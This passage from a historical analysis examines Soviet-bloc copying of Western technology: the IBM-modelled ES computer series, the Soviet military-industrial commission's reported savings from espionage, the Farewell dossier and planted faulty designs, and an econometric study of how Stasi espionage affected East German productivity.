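- The operating systems, which manage the machine's memory, files and devices, could be adapted. An East German ES-1040 even ran an unmodified IBM one. But Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate these systems as IBM had taken to write them.
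- Application programs were the easiest to take over. Western firms and users had written a great many, often in languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL that move fairly easily between machines.

Work on the operating systems was slow even though the programmers had IBM's material. The CIA blamed many small hardware differences and a lack of experience in integrating and testing large programs. Young programmers also hated the work, which was mostly tedious translation. They left the system's commands in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary beside them. If the Western judgement is right, copying saved little time on this part of the job, or the work of absorbing IBM's material used up the saving, at least compared with IBM's own schedule.

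### From the laboratory to the factory

The planners meant to start series production in 1970. The first ES-1020s reached customers in early 1972, but the Minsk plant then began redesigning the model. In August 1973 the CIA found that Soviet factories had built only several dozen machines and that the programme was at least three years late.

In a footnote, the analysts wrote that inspecting IBM machines probably reduced the time and effort needed for a Soviet prototype, but did not reduce the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) defines technology as the know-how to design, build, maintain and use a product, so acquiring the product provides only as much of that know-how as can be learned from it.

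The timing fits the CIA's distinction. Design work began in 1968 and the ES-1020 passed its tests in 1971, about three years later. Then the programme ran into shortages. The CIA worked out what it would take to build 3,000 of these small machines a year:

| Input | Needed for 3,000 machines | Soviet output in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Ferrite memory cores | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
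| Magnetic disk units | 10,000 | Negligible |

Even these output figures overstate the supply, because weapons makers and other computer projects wanted the same good circuits. Assembling the processors would have taken at least two million square feet of floor space, four times the size of the Minsk plant, the country's largest. That plant was still busy with the old Minsk-32, whose output was due to rise from 300 machines in 1972 to 900 in 1975.

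The CIA had pieced much of this together from the Soviet press and officials' remarks, but the chief designer, Przhijalkovskiy, later confirmed the main problems. In the second part of his *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, he admits that the chemical industry could not reliably make the plastic that sealed the circuits, so the circuits often failed. Disk makers lacked good magnetic varnish, precision bearings and metal plates. Because he ran the programme, he had little reason to invent such faults, though he had some reason to blame them on other ministries.

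A copied circuit design can still be hard to manufacture. Soviet engineers first reproduced the circuit diagrams of a Texas Instruments chip series exactly. American manufacturers diffused gold into selected parts of such chips to help the transistors switch off quickly. Soviet factories apparently could not control that process well enough, so the designers added an extra transistor to each circuit to reach a comparable speed.

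Enthusiastic Western articles could also mislead Soviet designers. The large ES-1050 had circuit boards with twelve layers, probably because American articles had praised multilayer boards so highly. American designers seldom used more than four layers for similar circuits, since every extra layer lowered the share of boards that worked. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers had not noticed the Americans losing their enthusiasm for multilayer boards. The ES-1050's circuits also ran very hot, and some of the machines barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

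A Polish computer comes close to a controlled test of how much the parts mattered. In 1974 a team in Wrocław finished the ES-1032, which had the same architecture as the Soviet ES models but used the full Texas Instruments range of circuits. It ran at 180,000 operations a second, while the Soviet ES-1022, finished a year later, managed 80,000. Its processor, memory and channels fitted into one cabinet instead of three. The shared architecture cannot explain these differences, and the circuits explain only part of them, because the Poles also used better boards and semiconductor memory. Soviet rules banned foreign parts that had no domestic equivalent, and the ES-1032 was admitted to the series only after a dispute at the top of the government.

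The CIA considered poor management a bigger problem than all these shortages. No single authority coordinated the institutes and ministries, and the factories had not adopted automated production or computerised testing. Przhijalkovskiy thought military inspectors made things worse by requiring every machine to withstand heavy shocks. This added weight and cost, although the armed forces bought no more than a fifth of the output. Levin defends the policy as good for quality.

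The Soviet Union imported some of the manufacturing equipment that the copied design did not provide. By 1973 it had bought several dozen precision etching machines for making circuit boards, most of them American, and reportedly two complete board factories from France. A French company later helped build a $55 million plant in Minsk that supplied boards to the whole programme.

### What the programme cost

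Dorodnitsyn estimated in 1967 that developing the hardware and software would cost 10 billion rubles. The CIA converted this to $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, nearly three times the cost of IBM's original programme, which was about $5 billion. The comparison is unreliable because the Soviet government set that rate, and it was a poor guide to what a ruble could buy.

The CIA's own price comparisons give a very different answer. The ES-1030 cost about 900,000 rubles and its rough IBM counterpart $250,000, or 3.6 rubles to the dollar. The ES-1050 cost 3.5 million rubles and its counterpart $1.7 million, or about 2.1 rubles to the dollar. At those rates, 10 billion rubles comes to between $2.8 billion and $4.9 billion, from a little over half of what IBM spent to almost the same amount. These rates are not reliable either, because the Soviet prices reflected the high cost of making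 prototypes. The 10 billion was also a forecast made before design work had properly begun, and the CIA did not break down either total. The figures show that copying was far from free, but not whether it cost more or less than the original.

The head count has a similar problem. The CIA reported that 300,000 people were involved, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000. The figure seems to come from a statement by Mikhail Rakovskiy, the deputy head of Soviet state planning, which Przhijalkovskiy quotes. Rakovskiy spoke of 20,000 scientists and engineers, plus 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. The 300,000 probably includes everyone employed at the participating factories, so the 20,000 is a better guide to the development effort.

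### Output, reliability and lag

The CIA's account gives no official production target for the 1970s. Its analysts inferred a goal of 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975 from training plans and from officials' promises, such as Rakovskiy's 12,000 to 15,000 third-generation computers in five years. They expected only a few hundred to be built in 1975. *A Tale of the Mirror World* puts the whole bloc's output at about 5,000 machines in the five years after the series appeared in 1973, and says it never exceeded a third of the yearly goal. That averages 1,000 a year, a third of the low end of the goal the CIA inferred. A forum post titled *RYAD* claims that more than 15,000 were eventually installed, which is plausible but weakly supported.

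The next table compares the main ES models with IBM's. The lag runs from 1965 for copies of the System/360 and from 1970–71 for machines modelled on its successor, the System/370. Several of the production dates are CIA estimates.

| Model | Modelled on | Operations per second | Production began | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 360/30 | 20,000 | 1972 | 7 years |
| ES-1030 | 360/40 | 70,000 | 1974 | 9 years |
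| ES-1040 (East German) | 360/50 | 250,000 | 1974 | 9 years |
| ES-1050 | 360/65 | 450,000 | 1976 | 11 years |
| ES-1035 | System/370 | 160,000 | 1978 | 7–8 years |
| ES-1055 (East German) | System/370 | 425,000 | 1979 | 8–9 years |
| ES-1060 | System/370 | 1,050,000 | 1979 | 8–9 years |

Copying did not reduce the Soviet Union's lag behind the leading country in computing. Goodman dates the first Soviet stored-program computer to 1951, two years after the first British one. The transistorised M-220 of 1964 came six years after the first large commercial transistor machine in America. The ES series was seven years or more behind. The lag might have grown further without the copying, but the series at best held it steady.

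The East German ES-1040 was the most successful of the early models. It was somewhat faster than the IBM 360/50, and its makers had more experience with high-quality manufacturing and easier access to Western technology. The Soviet machines improved more slowly. Fires broke out at some ES-1020 and ES-1022 sites, perhaps because of the circuit-board material. The ES-1060, planned for two million operations a second, reached about half that. Engineers in Minsk then reworked it as the ES-1061, which was twice as fast and three times as reliable. Between 1983 and 1988, 566 were sold. The later ES-1066 ran at five million operations a second.

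Raw speed is a poor guide to how people could use the machines. Levin concedes that ES installations did not have enough display terminals for many users to work interactively until 1985–87. By then personal computers were arriving and the ES era was ending.

### Tied to IBM's path

IBM brought out the System/370 in 1970, before the Soviet Union had delivered any copies of the System/360. The bloc's designers met in July 1972 to discuss copying the new series too. They had little choice by then, because a break with IBM would have cut them off from new IBM software and wasted the programs and training they had already paid for. When they needed smaller computers, they copied another American model, the PDP-11 from Digital Equipment Corporation, for the same reasons.

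In 1980 the CIA expected this commitment to copying IBM to widen the gap. It estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and predicted that it would be about fifteen years behind in the late 1980s, using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s. Gustafson observed that Western hardware became obsolete before the Soviets had finished copying it. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into confidential microprograms, so the CIA expected Soviet agents to concentrate on IBM itself. A follower that copies a leader's system to stay compatible with it has to keep obtaining the leader's designs, and the leader can make that harder.

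The programme also taught Soviet programmers less than it might have. By 1980 they had added no significant improvements to IBM's operating systems, and the CIA thought they did not really understand why IBM had structured the systems as it did. Tupolev's bureau, by contrast, had gone on from the Tu-4 to design larger bombers of its own. Przhijalkovskiy disputes part of this account of the software. He describes one later operating system, written in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, as wholly original, although the CIA found the Czechoslovak version similar to an IBM product.

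### The domestic school

Critics say the 1969 decision destroyed a capable school of computer design. The BESM-6 is their best evidence, since it shows that the country had good designers. Rameev's departure also supports their case, as do the years that many programmers spent translating IBM's code.

"Destroyed" is too strong, however, because factories went on making the BESM-6 until 1983 and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus supercomputers separately from the ES programme. The school lost its chance to set the national standard, which Lebedev had not wanted to compete for on the ministry's terms. Good design had not solved the production problem either. Soviet factories sold 454 BESM-6s in sixteen years, fewer than the number of ES-1061s they sold in about five. In a planned economy, sales reflect what factories could make as well as what customers wanted, but either way the BESM-6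 would not have equipped thousands of offices.

The strongest argument for copying IBM is the software it made available. Levin says that nobody in the Soviet Union was then seriously trying to write operating systems, databases and translators to rival IBM's. ES customers got these from the manufacturer, along with several programming languages and access to a huge stock of Western programs. By 1979 ES machines made up about 72 per cent of all Soviet computers. However, Levin and Przhijalkovskiy both helped to run the programme and defend it. Access to the software also did not guarantee that customers could use it well, as the CIA found that maintenance, documentation and user support remained poor.

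A Soviet design would have needed the same circuits, disks and boards as the copy, so copying probably did not bring large numbers of modern computers into use much earlier, even if it shortened the work on the first prototypes. It more likely saved time on application software, because the Soviets would otherwise have had to write thousands of programs themselves, starting nearly a decade behind. Nobody has credibly estimated how many years this saved. Przhijalkovskiy thought his colleagues had missed the lesson of the Polish machine, because they kept arguing about architecture when the problem was the components.

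## The Soviet government's own count of its savings, 1976-1985

Historians have to estimate what the Soviet Union saved by copying the B-29 and the IBM computers, but for military research in the late 1970s we also have the Soviet government's own estimate. Soviet ministries had to report each year how much Western technology had saved them. In 1981 a KGB officer began passing documents on the programme to acquire this technology to France, and in 1985 the US government published the totals.

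### From a request to a reported saving

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, oversaw all Soviet weapons development. Its members included the ministers responsible for aircraft, missiles, radar, electronics and the other main defence industries. The commission also ran the national programme for acquiring Western military technology. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes a yearly cycle:

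1. Design bureaus in twelve industries asked for the documents or equipment they wanted.
2. The VPK turned the requests it approved into lists of "requirements". An entry could specify the item, the ministry that wanted it, its priority, the agency that was to get it and the most that agency could spend. Some entries also named a firm or a person who had it.
3. The KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and other Soviet bodies went after the items, with help from East European intelligence services.
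4. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what arrived and monitored how well industry absorbed it.
5. The ministries evaluated the results. The VPK combined their evaluations in an annual report, which gave the number of documents and samples, the requirements met and the gross savings in rubles. The report went to the head of government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies for the collecting agencies.

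The requirements were specific. In the mid-1970s the ministry that built the ES computers wanted documents on three models of the IBM System/370, with operating-system data no older than 1974. One top-priority requirement carried a budget of up to 170,000 rubles for samples and documents on digital memory for cruise missiles. The VPK also approved over 200,000 rubles for documents alone, covering selected American research on missile defence. In total it set aside about half a billion rubles a year, which American analysts valued at $1.4 billion.

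The reported savings come from the VPK's programme, which mostly sought documents and single samples. The trade ministry and the intelligence services ran a separate programme that bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories, often through middlemen who evaded export controls.

### Vetrov's documents

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer and a colonel in Directorate T, the KGB unit that collected foreign science and technology. He evaluated what its officers brought in, so he saw summaries of the whole effort. He gave French intelligence, which called him Farewell, photographs of about 4,000 documents. They included reports on the directorate's goals, achievements and unmet objectives, and the names of more than 200 officers working abroad. Gus Weiss, who read the material while on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, writes in *Duping the Soviets* that President Mitterrand told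 Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981. Vetrov's spying ended around January 1982, when he stabbed a fellow officer to death and the investigation exposed him.

The Pentagon released its paper on 18 September 1985 without naming an author or mentioning Vetrov. Robert Gates, then in charge of analysis at the CIA, hinted at who had written it when he told recipients that they might "find the graphics and style familiar" (Gates 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). Officials at the press conference refused to say how they had obtained the Soviet estimates, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup*. An expert panel made Vetrov's connection to the paper public in 1987 in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, which describes the Farewell papers as a major source for the 1985 paper.

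Vetrov could have supplied complete figures for the five-year plan of 1976–80 and perhaps some for 1981, so the paper's figures for "the early 1980s" must cover a very short period or come from other sources. The paper's total for 1981–85 was a projection.

### The reported totals

| | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Requirements on the lists | More than 3,500 a year in the early 1980s, roughly a third of them met |
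| Requirements fully met | More than 3,500 in 1976–80 |
| Hardware collected | 6,000–10,000 pieces a year, about half of them used |
| Documents collected | About 100,000 a year, about a fifth of them used |
| Research projects that benefited | Over 4,000 a year in the late 1970s, over 5,000 in the early 1980s |
| Savings in research costs | 1.4 billion rubles in 1976–80 |

Sources give different figures for the share of requirements the collectors met. The National Academies panel put it at half for 1976–80, and Weiss put it at two thirds to three quarters for the KGB's officers. These figures may be compatible with a third a year, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If the collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year, they would have met 56 per cent of an original batch after two years and 70 per cent after three.

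The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and NASA's reports were the most important unclassified source on aerospace. The savings therefore include what Soviet engineers gained from reading published research. Theft mattered more for the best material, since the intelligence services were involved in about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that the Soviets rated most significant. These made up 5 to 10 per cent of the requirements met, or about 175 to 350 in five years.

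The industries that received the most hardware did not always report the largest savings:

| Industry | Rank by hardware received | Rank by rubles saved |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 1 | 4 |
| Chemicals | 2 | 10 |
| Petroleum and petrochemicals | 3 | 9 |
| Communications equipment | 4 | 3 |
| Electrical equipment | 5 | 12 |
| Aviation | 6 | 2 |

The industry that made armour and electro-optical equipment reported the largest share of the savings, almost 20 per cent of the 1.4 billion rubles. In armour, Soviet technology was already as good as the West's or better. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, that prior knowledge helps an organisation use knowledge from outside. The ranking may also reflect the accounting, because the ministries counted savings in research costs. A chemical plant that put foreign equipment straight into production would have had little to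 report.

Western material more often raised the technical level of Soviet projects than saved time on them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave a breakdown for the early 1980s, which the Los Angeles Times printed. The material raised the technical level of the work in 66 per cent of projects, shortened or eliminated stages of research in 27 per cent, prompted a new project in 5 per cent and changed the direction of an existing one in 2 per cent. Out of 5,000 projects, that makes about 1,350 shortened, 250 begun and 100 redirected. Electronics and armour accounted for more than half of the total, and they also benefited mostly through a higher technical level.

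The American analysts considered the new and redirected projects the most valuable, because they gave Soviet designers new ideas and kept them out of dead ends. However, new projects also add to research spending. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said the shortened projects saved up to two years when research was already well advanced and up to five when it was at an earlier stage, but it gave no average. In one of its examples, Western documents cut research on a new generation of munitions fuzes by two years.

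### A fighter radar and a memory tester

The largest saving in the paper came from documents on the American F-18 fighter and its radar, which the Soviets estimated had saved their aviation and radar industries some five years of development and 35 million rubles (about $55 million). This kind of radar lets a pilot find and shoot at an aircraft flying below him, even though the ground reflects a much stronger signal than the target does. The radar separates the two signals by small differences in frequency, using the fast Fourier transform, a quick method of calculating which frequencies a signal contains. Soviet engineers adopted American algorithms of this kind, along with methods for designing components, mapping terrain and sharpening the radar's resolution.

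Algorithms are among the easier things to copy from documents, since engineers can test them on their own computers. Running them in an aircraft still requires a fast enough processor, which a factory has to build. The documents also helped the Soviets write specifications for equipment to jam the F-18's radar, which would have been hard to do from Soviet research alone.

The National Academies panel counted this type of radar among the most significant losses to espionage, so a large gross saving is believable, but the exact figure is harder to accept. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also lists William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who spied for Poland from 1978 to 1981, and credits his material with advancing Soviet technology by "about five years". The two estimates may partly cover the same documents. The conversion into labour is also rough. Elsewhere, the paper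 equates almost half a billion rubles with over 100,000 man-years of research, or at most 5,000 rubles per man-year. At that rate, 35 million rubles would be at least 7,000 man-years, but the analysts wrote only that the labour part of the saving was "over a thousand". It is also unclear whether the radar was holding up the fighter.

The other example is the Xincom tester, a machine from the American firm Fairchild that checks whether memory chips work. In the early 1980s the Soviet electronics ministry asked for a sample and its documents, and the VPK authorized spending up to 4.5 million rubles. The collectors obtained a tester, and Soviet engineers copied its design concepts, reportedly saving several hundred man-years of development.

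If "several hundred" man-years means 300 to 900, the labour was worth at most 1.5 to 4.5 million rubles, no more than the budget for buying the machine. But the ministry also wanted testers in quantity for its production lines, so the budget probably covered more than one, and the price paid is unknown. The man-years also leave out the tester's usefulness in the factory and for studying Western chips. The National Academies panel thought diverting a few units of most products had little military significance, but it made an exception for key manufacturing equipment, because a few such machines can help produce large quantities of other things.

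### Costs missing from the count

The VPK reported gross savings, without subtracting the cost of collecting and adapting the material. The collection fund of half a billion rubles a year came to 2.5 billion over five years, while the ministries reported savings of 1.4 billion. Even in 1980, after doubling in four years, annual savings were only about 400 million. If the collectors had spent the whole fund, collection alone would have cost more than the ministries saved.

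They probably did not spend it all, since they met only about a third of the requirements each year. The savings figure is also incomplete, because it covers only part of what the Soviets acquired and probably leaves out capital costs. The ministries also counted only the first year of continuing savings, such as the 20 million rubles a year saved by using Western fibreglass technology for submarine air tanks. The published figures are therefore not enough to show whether the programme saved money overall.

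Many of the savings were also forecasts. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, most of the savings claimed for 1980 were in long-term research for weapons of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Nobody could know in 1980 whether a shortened study would lead to an earlier weapon.

The ministries that requested the material also judged its value, and a good result supported their next request. The collecting agencies benefited from high figures too. The American analysts conceded that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but thought these estimates were conservative. The National Academies panel warned that the people who wrote the Farewell papers may have had an interest in exaggerating their success. The most believable figure is probably the four fifths of documents that industry did not use, because it made neither the ministries nor the spies look good.

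The American publishers also had an interest, because the administration wanted tighter export controls. Weinberger used the paper to argue that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union", and Gates sent copies to a Senate aide and to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. The government published selected totals and examples instead of the Soviet reports, so outsiders could not check its choices.

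The panel was not neutral either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, it wanted looser controls and estimated that the existing ones cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year. But it had seen intelligence evidence and accepted that the Soviet effort was massive and often effective, so its doubts about the value of the results deserve some weight.

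The 1985 paper admitted, against the administration's case, that the time the Soviet Union needed to get an advanced weapon into service "remains about the same", although the weapons were more sophisticated. The analysts thought Soviet basic research was good, but that industry was weak at design, testing and integration, and at turning a device into something factories could produce in quantity. The VPK's savings were thus mostly in research, while the delays came later. There may still have been a net saving, because equally sophisticated weapons might have taken longer without Western help. That help seems to have improved Soviet weapons more than it sped up their delivery.

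### The claim of $100 billion

A far larger figure was already in circulation by December 1984, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* reported "conservative estimates" presented to Congress that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union "far in excess of $100 billion" in military research and development. The article gives neither the method behind the estimates nor the period they cover.

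At the exchange rate the Pentagon used for research savings, 1.4 billion rubles is about $2.2 billion. The savings for 1980 were about $640 million. At that amount each year, it would take more than 150 years to save $100 billion, and forty years, enough to cover the whole period since the Second World War, would save about $26 billion. Adding the bulk purchases of factory equipment and the missing capital costs would raise the total. Pricing every document at what Americans had spent on the original research would also raise it, but would include documents that nobody used.

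The Defense Department commissioned its own study of the Soviet savings, and it appeared in 1985. The National Academies panel and the experts it consulted found the study's method and conclusions "unconvincing".

### Continued dependence

If the savings had been very large, the Soviet lag should have shrunk, and American officials said that in electronics it had. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in 1985. It attributed most of this to factory equipment, including more than 2,500 major pieces obtained through the trade programme. The National Academies panel found the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and did not think it was catching up. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that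 the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The estimates may differ partly because some used the best Soviet samples and others used ordinary production. Sagdeev knew Soviet science from inside and had no export policy to defend, so the 4-to-6-year estimate seems too low.

The Pentagon's analysts expected copying to become harder. Soviet engineers had modelled one microprocessor so closely on Intel's 8080A that they worked the American part number into their own, KR580IK80A. To copy newer chips, they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how these fitted together and master the complex manufacturing steps. The analysts thought this could widen the gap again.

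They also thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union could reduce its dependence on Western technology in the 1980s or 1990s without falling further behind, even if it reformed its economy. They blamed poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy. Soviet officials compared every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it, so Western firms were in effect choosing the direction of Soviet work, as IBM had done for the ES computers. The National Academies panel suggested that relying on generally outdated Western equipment may have preserved the Soviet lag or even increased it.

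### Planted designs

The Americans learned from Vetrov's documents what the Soviets still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA director, that the United States supply some of these items, altered to look genuine at first and fail later. Casey agreed, and the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies. Weiss writes that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and that the Pentagon passed on misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

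A follower that relies on theft is vulnerable to planted errors. If 20 documents in a batch of 1,000 are false, engineers who cannot tell which ones have to check all 1,000 or accept some failures. Weiss expected the operation to work even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had collected. Planted errors do the most harm to the followers who depend most on copying, because a team that understands a design well enough to find the hidden fault can also manage better without the design.

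How much harm the operation did is uncertain. Weiss gives no figures, and he had a reason to call it a great success because he had proposed it. His list of results also includes the Soviet space shuttle, which he describes as a rejected NASA design. But the Soviets had been collecting NASA's open reports on the shuttle since the mid-1970s, years before the operation began.

The KGB also suffered losses when its officers were exposed. Weiss says that Western governments expelled or compromised about 200 officers and their sources, and that the KGB's technology collection in Europe collapsed. However, some officers of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, escaped, and the GRU had been meeting two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several defence ministries.

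Weiss's account gives little support to the popular but disputed story that doctored control software made a Siberian gas pipeline explode in 1982. He mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. He made his proposal only in January 1982, so the Americans would have had less than a year to prepare the software, get it to Soviet buyers and have it installed.

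## What espionage added to East German productivity

Soviet ministries estimated their own savings, but independent researchers have estimated what East Germany gained. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared sixteen East German industries over two decades to see whether those that received more stolen Western information caught up faster. They concluded that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

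Unlike a single project such as the Tu-4, East German industry allows a comparison between industries that received more stolen material and those that received little, all under the same government and Western embargo.

### The Stasi's register

The Ministry for State Security (Stasi) was East Germany's secret police and intelligence service. Its foreign branch had a science and technology section with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. State firms sent wish lists, and informants in the West supplied what they could get. Most informants were salaried employees such as engineers, often in middle-ranking jobs. Evaluators recorded the date of each delivery, the informant's code name and some keywords in an electronic register called SIRA.

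SIRA survived the collapse of the East German state by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of information that 2,968 informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. Half of them delivered four or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington, code-named FROEBEL, delivered 5,344.

The keywords describe subjects, so the two economists had to match them to industries. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), an earlier draft that sets out the method at length, Glitz and Meyersson assigned just over half of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of the sixteen industries. This placed 151,627 pieces. About two thirds of those, 100,279, concerned office machines, computers and electronics, and chemicals came second with 33,409. A piece with keywords from two industries counted fully in both. The count is a crude measure because it gives a complete set of manufacturing instructions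 the same weight as a brochure.

### Measuring the effect

The study measures productivity as total factor productivity, or TFP, which is how much an industry produces from a given number of workers and a given stock of machines and buildings. In the usual formula,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The draft sets α, capital's share, at about one third. If an industry's workforce and capital both grow by 10 per cent and its output grows by 15 per cent, its TFP rises by about 4.5 per cent. Better methods and designs raise TFP, but so does anything else that gets more out of the same workers and machines.

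The East German statistics are a weak point of the study. It relies on figures that the statistician Gerhard Heske reconstructed from confidential internal documents, which were less open to political manipulation than the published ones. He converted East German prices using goods that had sold in both currencies around the monetary union of July 1990. Because the study looks at changes in productivity, a constant error in the East German level would not matter much, but an error that grew over time would. New electronic products could cause such an error, since they are hard to value in an economy without market prices.

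The main regression in the draft is, in simplified notation,

G(t+3) − G(t) = ρI + ηP − θG(t) + industry effect + year effect + error

G is the natural logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP in the same industry, so the left-hand side is the change in the gap over three years. I is the number of pieces of information the industry received over the previous three years, per million euros of its output. P is the difference between West and East German patent applications per million euros of output, a stand-in for each side's own research. The term with θ accounts for the fact that wide gaps tend to narrow by themselves.

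The industry effect removes any steady tendency of one industry to catch up or fall behind, and the year effect removes whatever affected all industries at once. A negative coefficient ρ then means that an industry's gap narrowed unusually fast after an unusually large delivery of stolen information. The draft uses three-year periods because a factory can seldom turn a document into higher output within a year.

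### Where the Stasi sent its spies

The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that East Germany already expected to catch up, in which case the estimates would credit espionage with progress that had other causes. The estimates could also understate the effect of espionage if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind, or if informants found more to take when West German firms were innovating quickly.

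Glitz and Meyersson used two instrumental variables to deal with this. An instrumental variable is something that changes the flow of information but has no other connection with productivity. For the first, they used only informants who were already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed in response to later plans, and assumed that these informants kept reporting on the same industries in the same proportions. For the second, they used informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired, lost their jobs or feared arrest. If an industry's gap narrows more slowly after a productive informant stops reporting, the likely cause is the missing information.

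The draft's estimates of ρ were:

| Method | Estimate of ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | −0.049 | 0.013 |
| Without the electronics industry | −0.043 | 0.017 |
| Dividing each piece between industries by its keywords | −0.086 | 0.024 |
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.066 | 0.025 |
| Informants who stopped reporting | −0.121 | 0.035 |

All five estimates have the same sign, and the two instrumental-variable estimates are larger than the main one, so there is no evidence that the Stasi simply targeted industries whose productivity would have grown anyway. But neither instrument is perfect. West German counter-intelligence may have worked hardest in the fastest-moving industries, which would exaggerate the last estimate. The government could also have given a favoured industry better engineers along with more stolen documents, and patent counts would capture only part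 of that.

A further check used the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, none of which received the Stasi's material. If the result came from something specific to West German industry, those gaps should also have narrowed after large deliveries to East Germany. But the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero for every country except Luxembourg, where the gap appeared to widen slightly.

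### The size of the gain

In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson found that one standard deviation more information reduced the logarithmic gap by 7.3 points. That would have cut a West German lead of 2.8 to 1, about the average in the draft, to 2.6 to 1. The estimate in the draft was 6.9 points, with a range of roughly 3 to 11 points at two standard errors either side.

The 13.3 per cent comes from a simulation that sets the flow of information to zero and recalculates East German productivity from the early 1970s to 1989. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain: espionage kept East German productivity, relative to West German, about 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been (1 ÷ 0.867 = 1.15). Earlier drafts gave lower figures, from about 6 to 10 per cent, because the two economists were still revising their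 estimates. Some drafts also reported how much wider the productivity gap would have been without espionage, instead of how much lower the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been.

Between the June 2017 draft and the published version, the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in information hardly changed, but the simulated total roughly doubled. The total therefore depends heavily on how the simulation carries gains forward. It is also statistically imprecise. The draft's simulation used a coefficient for East German productivity of 0.027, with a standard error of 0.010. If the published coefficient is proportionally as imprecise, the true value behind the 13.3 per cent estimate could be anywhere from about 4 to about 22 per cent.

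East Germany was far behind West Germany with or without espionage. Two of the 2017 versions put West German productivity in 1989 at 2.9 and 3.6 times the East German level, which means East German productivity was 28 to 35 per cent of West German productivity. Reducing the East German level by 13.3 per cent lowers that range to 24 to 30 per cent.

The gain looks larger when compared with East Germany's own growth. A gain of 15 per cent over 17 years is about 0.8 per cent a year, while TFP in the average East German industry grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the draft's data. Espionage would then account for roughly half of the growth. The comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of the study and gives small industries the same weight as large ones, but a share this large is a reason to suspect that the true effect was smaller.

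### A few valuable pieces

Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. From 1980 the Stasi rated material on a five-point scale, and only 2.8 per cent of the rated pieces got the top mark, "very valuable". In the draft, one of these pieces had about 70 times the effect of the average piece. The great majority were rated "valuable" or "average" and had no measurable effect. Similarly, Soviet industry left four fifths of the documents unused.

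However, low-rated pieces also seemed to narrow the gap, and by more than the "valuable" ones did. The evaluators may have misjudged some material, or the estimates may reflect something other than quality. The finding that a few pieces mattered most is more reliable than any particular multiple.

Espionage also had a larger effect in industries that were already close to the West German level. The draft divided its observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap, and the estimate of ρ was −0.388 in the group closest to West Germany, −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two, and −0.032 in the furthest, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is what one would expect from absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and apply outside knowledge. There is no sign that the closest industries gained less because they could have managed alone. But the study measures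 productivity, not how soon a particular product arrived, and even the closest industries still had individual products and processes to learn about.

### Less research at home

The published study finds that the stolen information partly replaced East Germany's own research. In the draft, one standard deviation more information was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, compared with an average of 0.31. That would be a drop of about half, though the estimate is imprecise and patents are an imperfect measure of research in a planned economy.

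Doing less research can save a follower money, because it does not repeat work that others have done. The Stasi itself estimated that it had saved the economy about 75 million marks of research spending. But East German engineers also lost practice. The draft's simulation allows for this by letting East Germany patent more once the stolen information stops, which makes up about a quarter of the lost productivity. Without that adjustment, the estimated benefit of the spying would be too high.

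Meyersson told *Science* in 2017, as quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage was "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. The East German government was trying to reach the world level in microelectronics.

### The one-megabit chip

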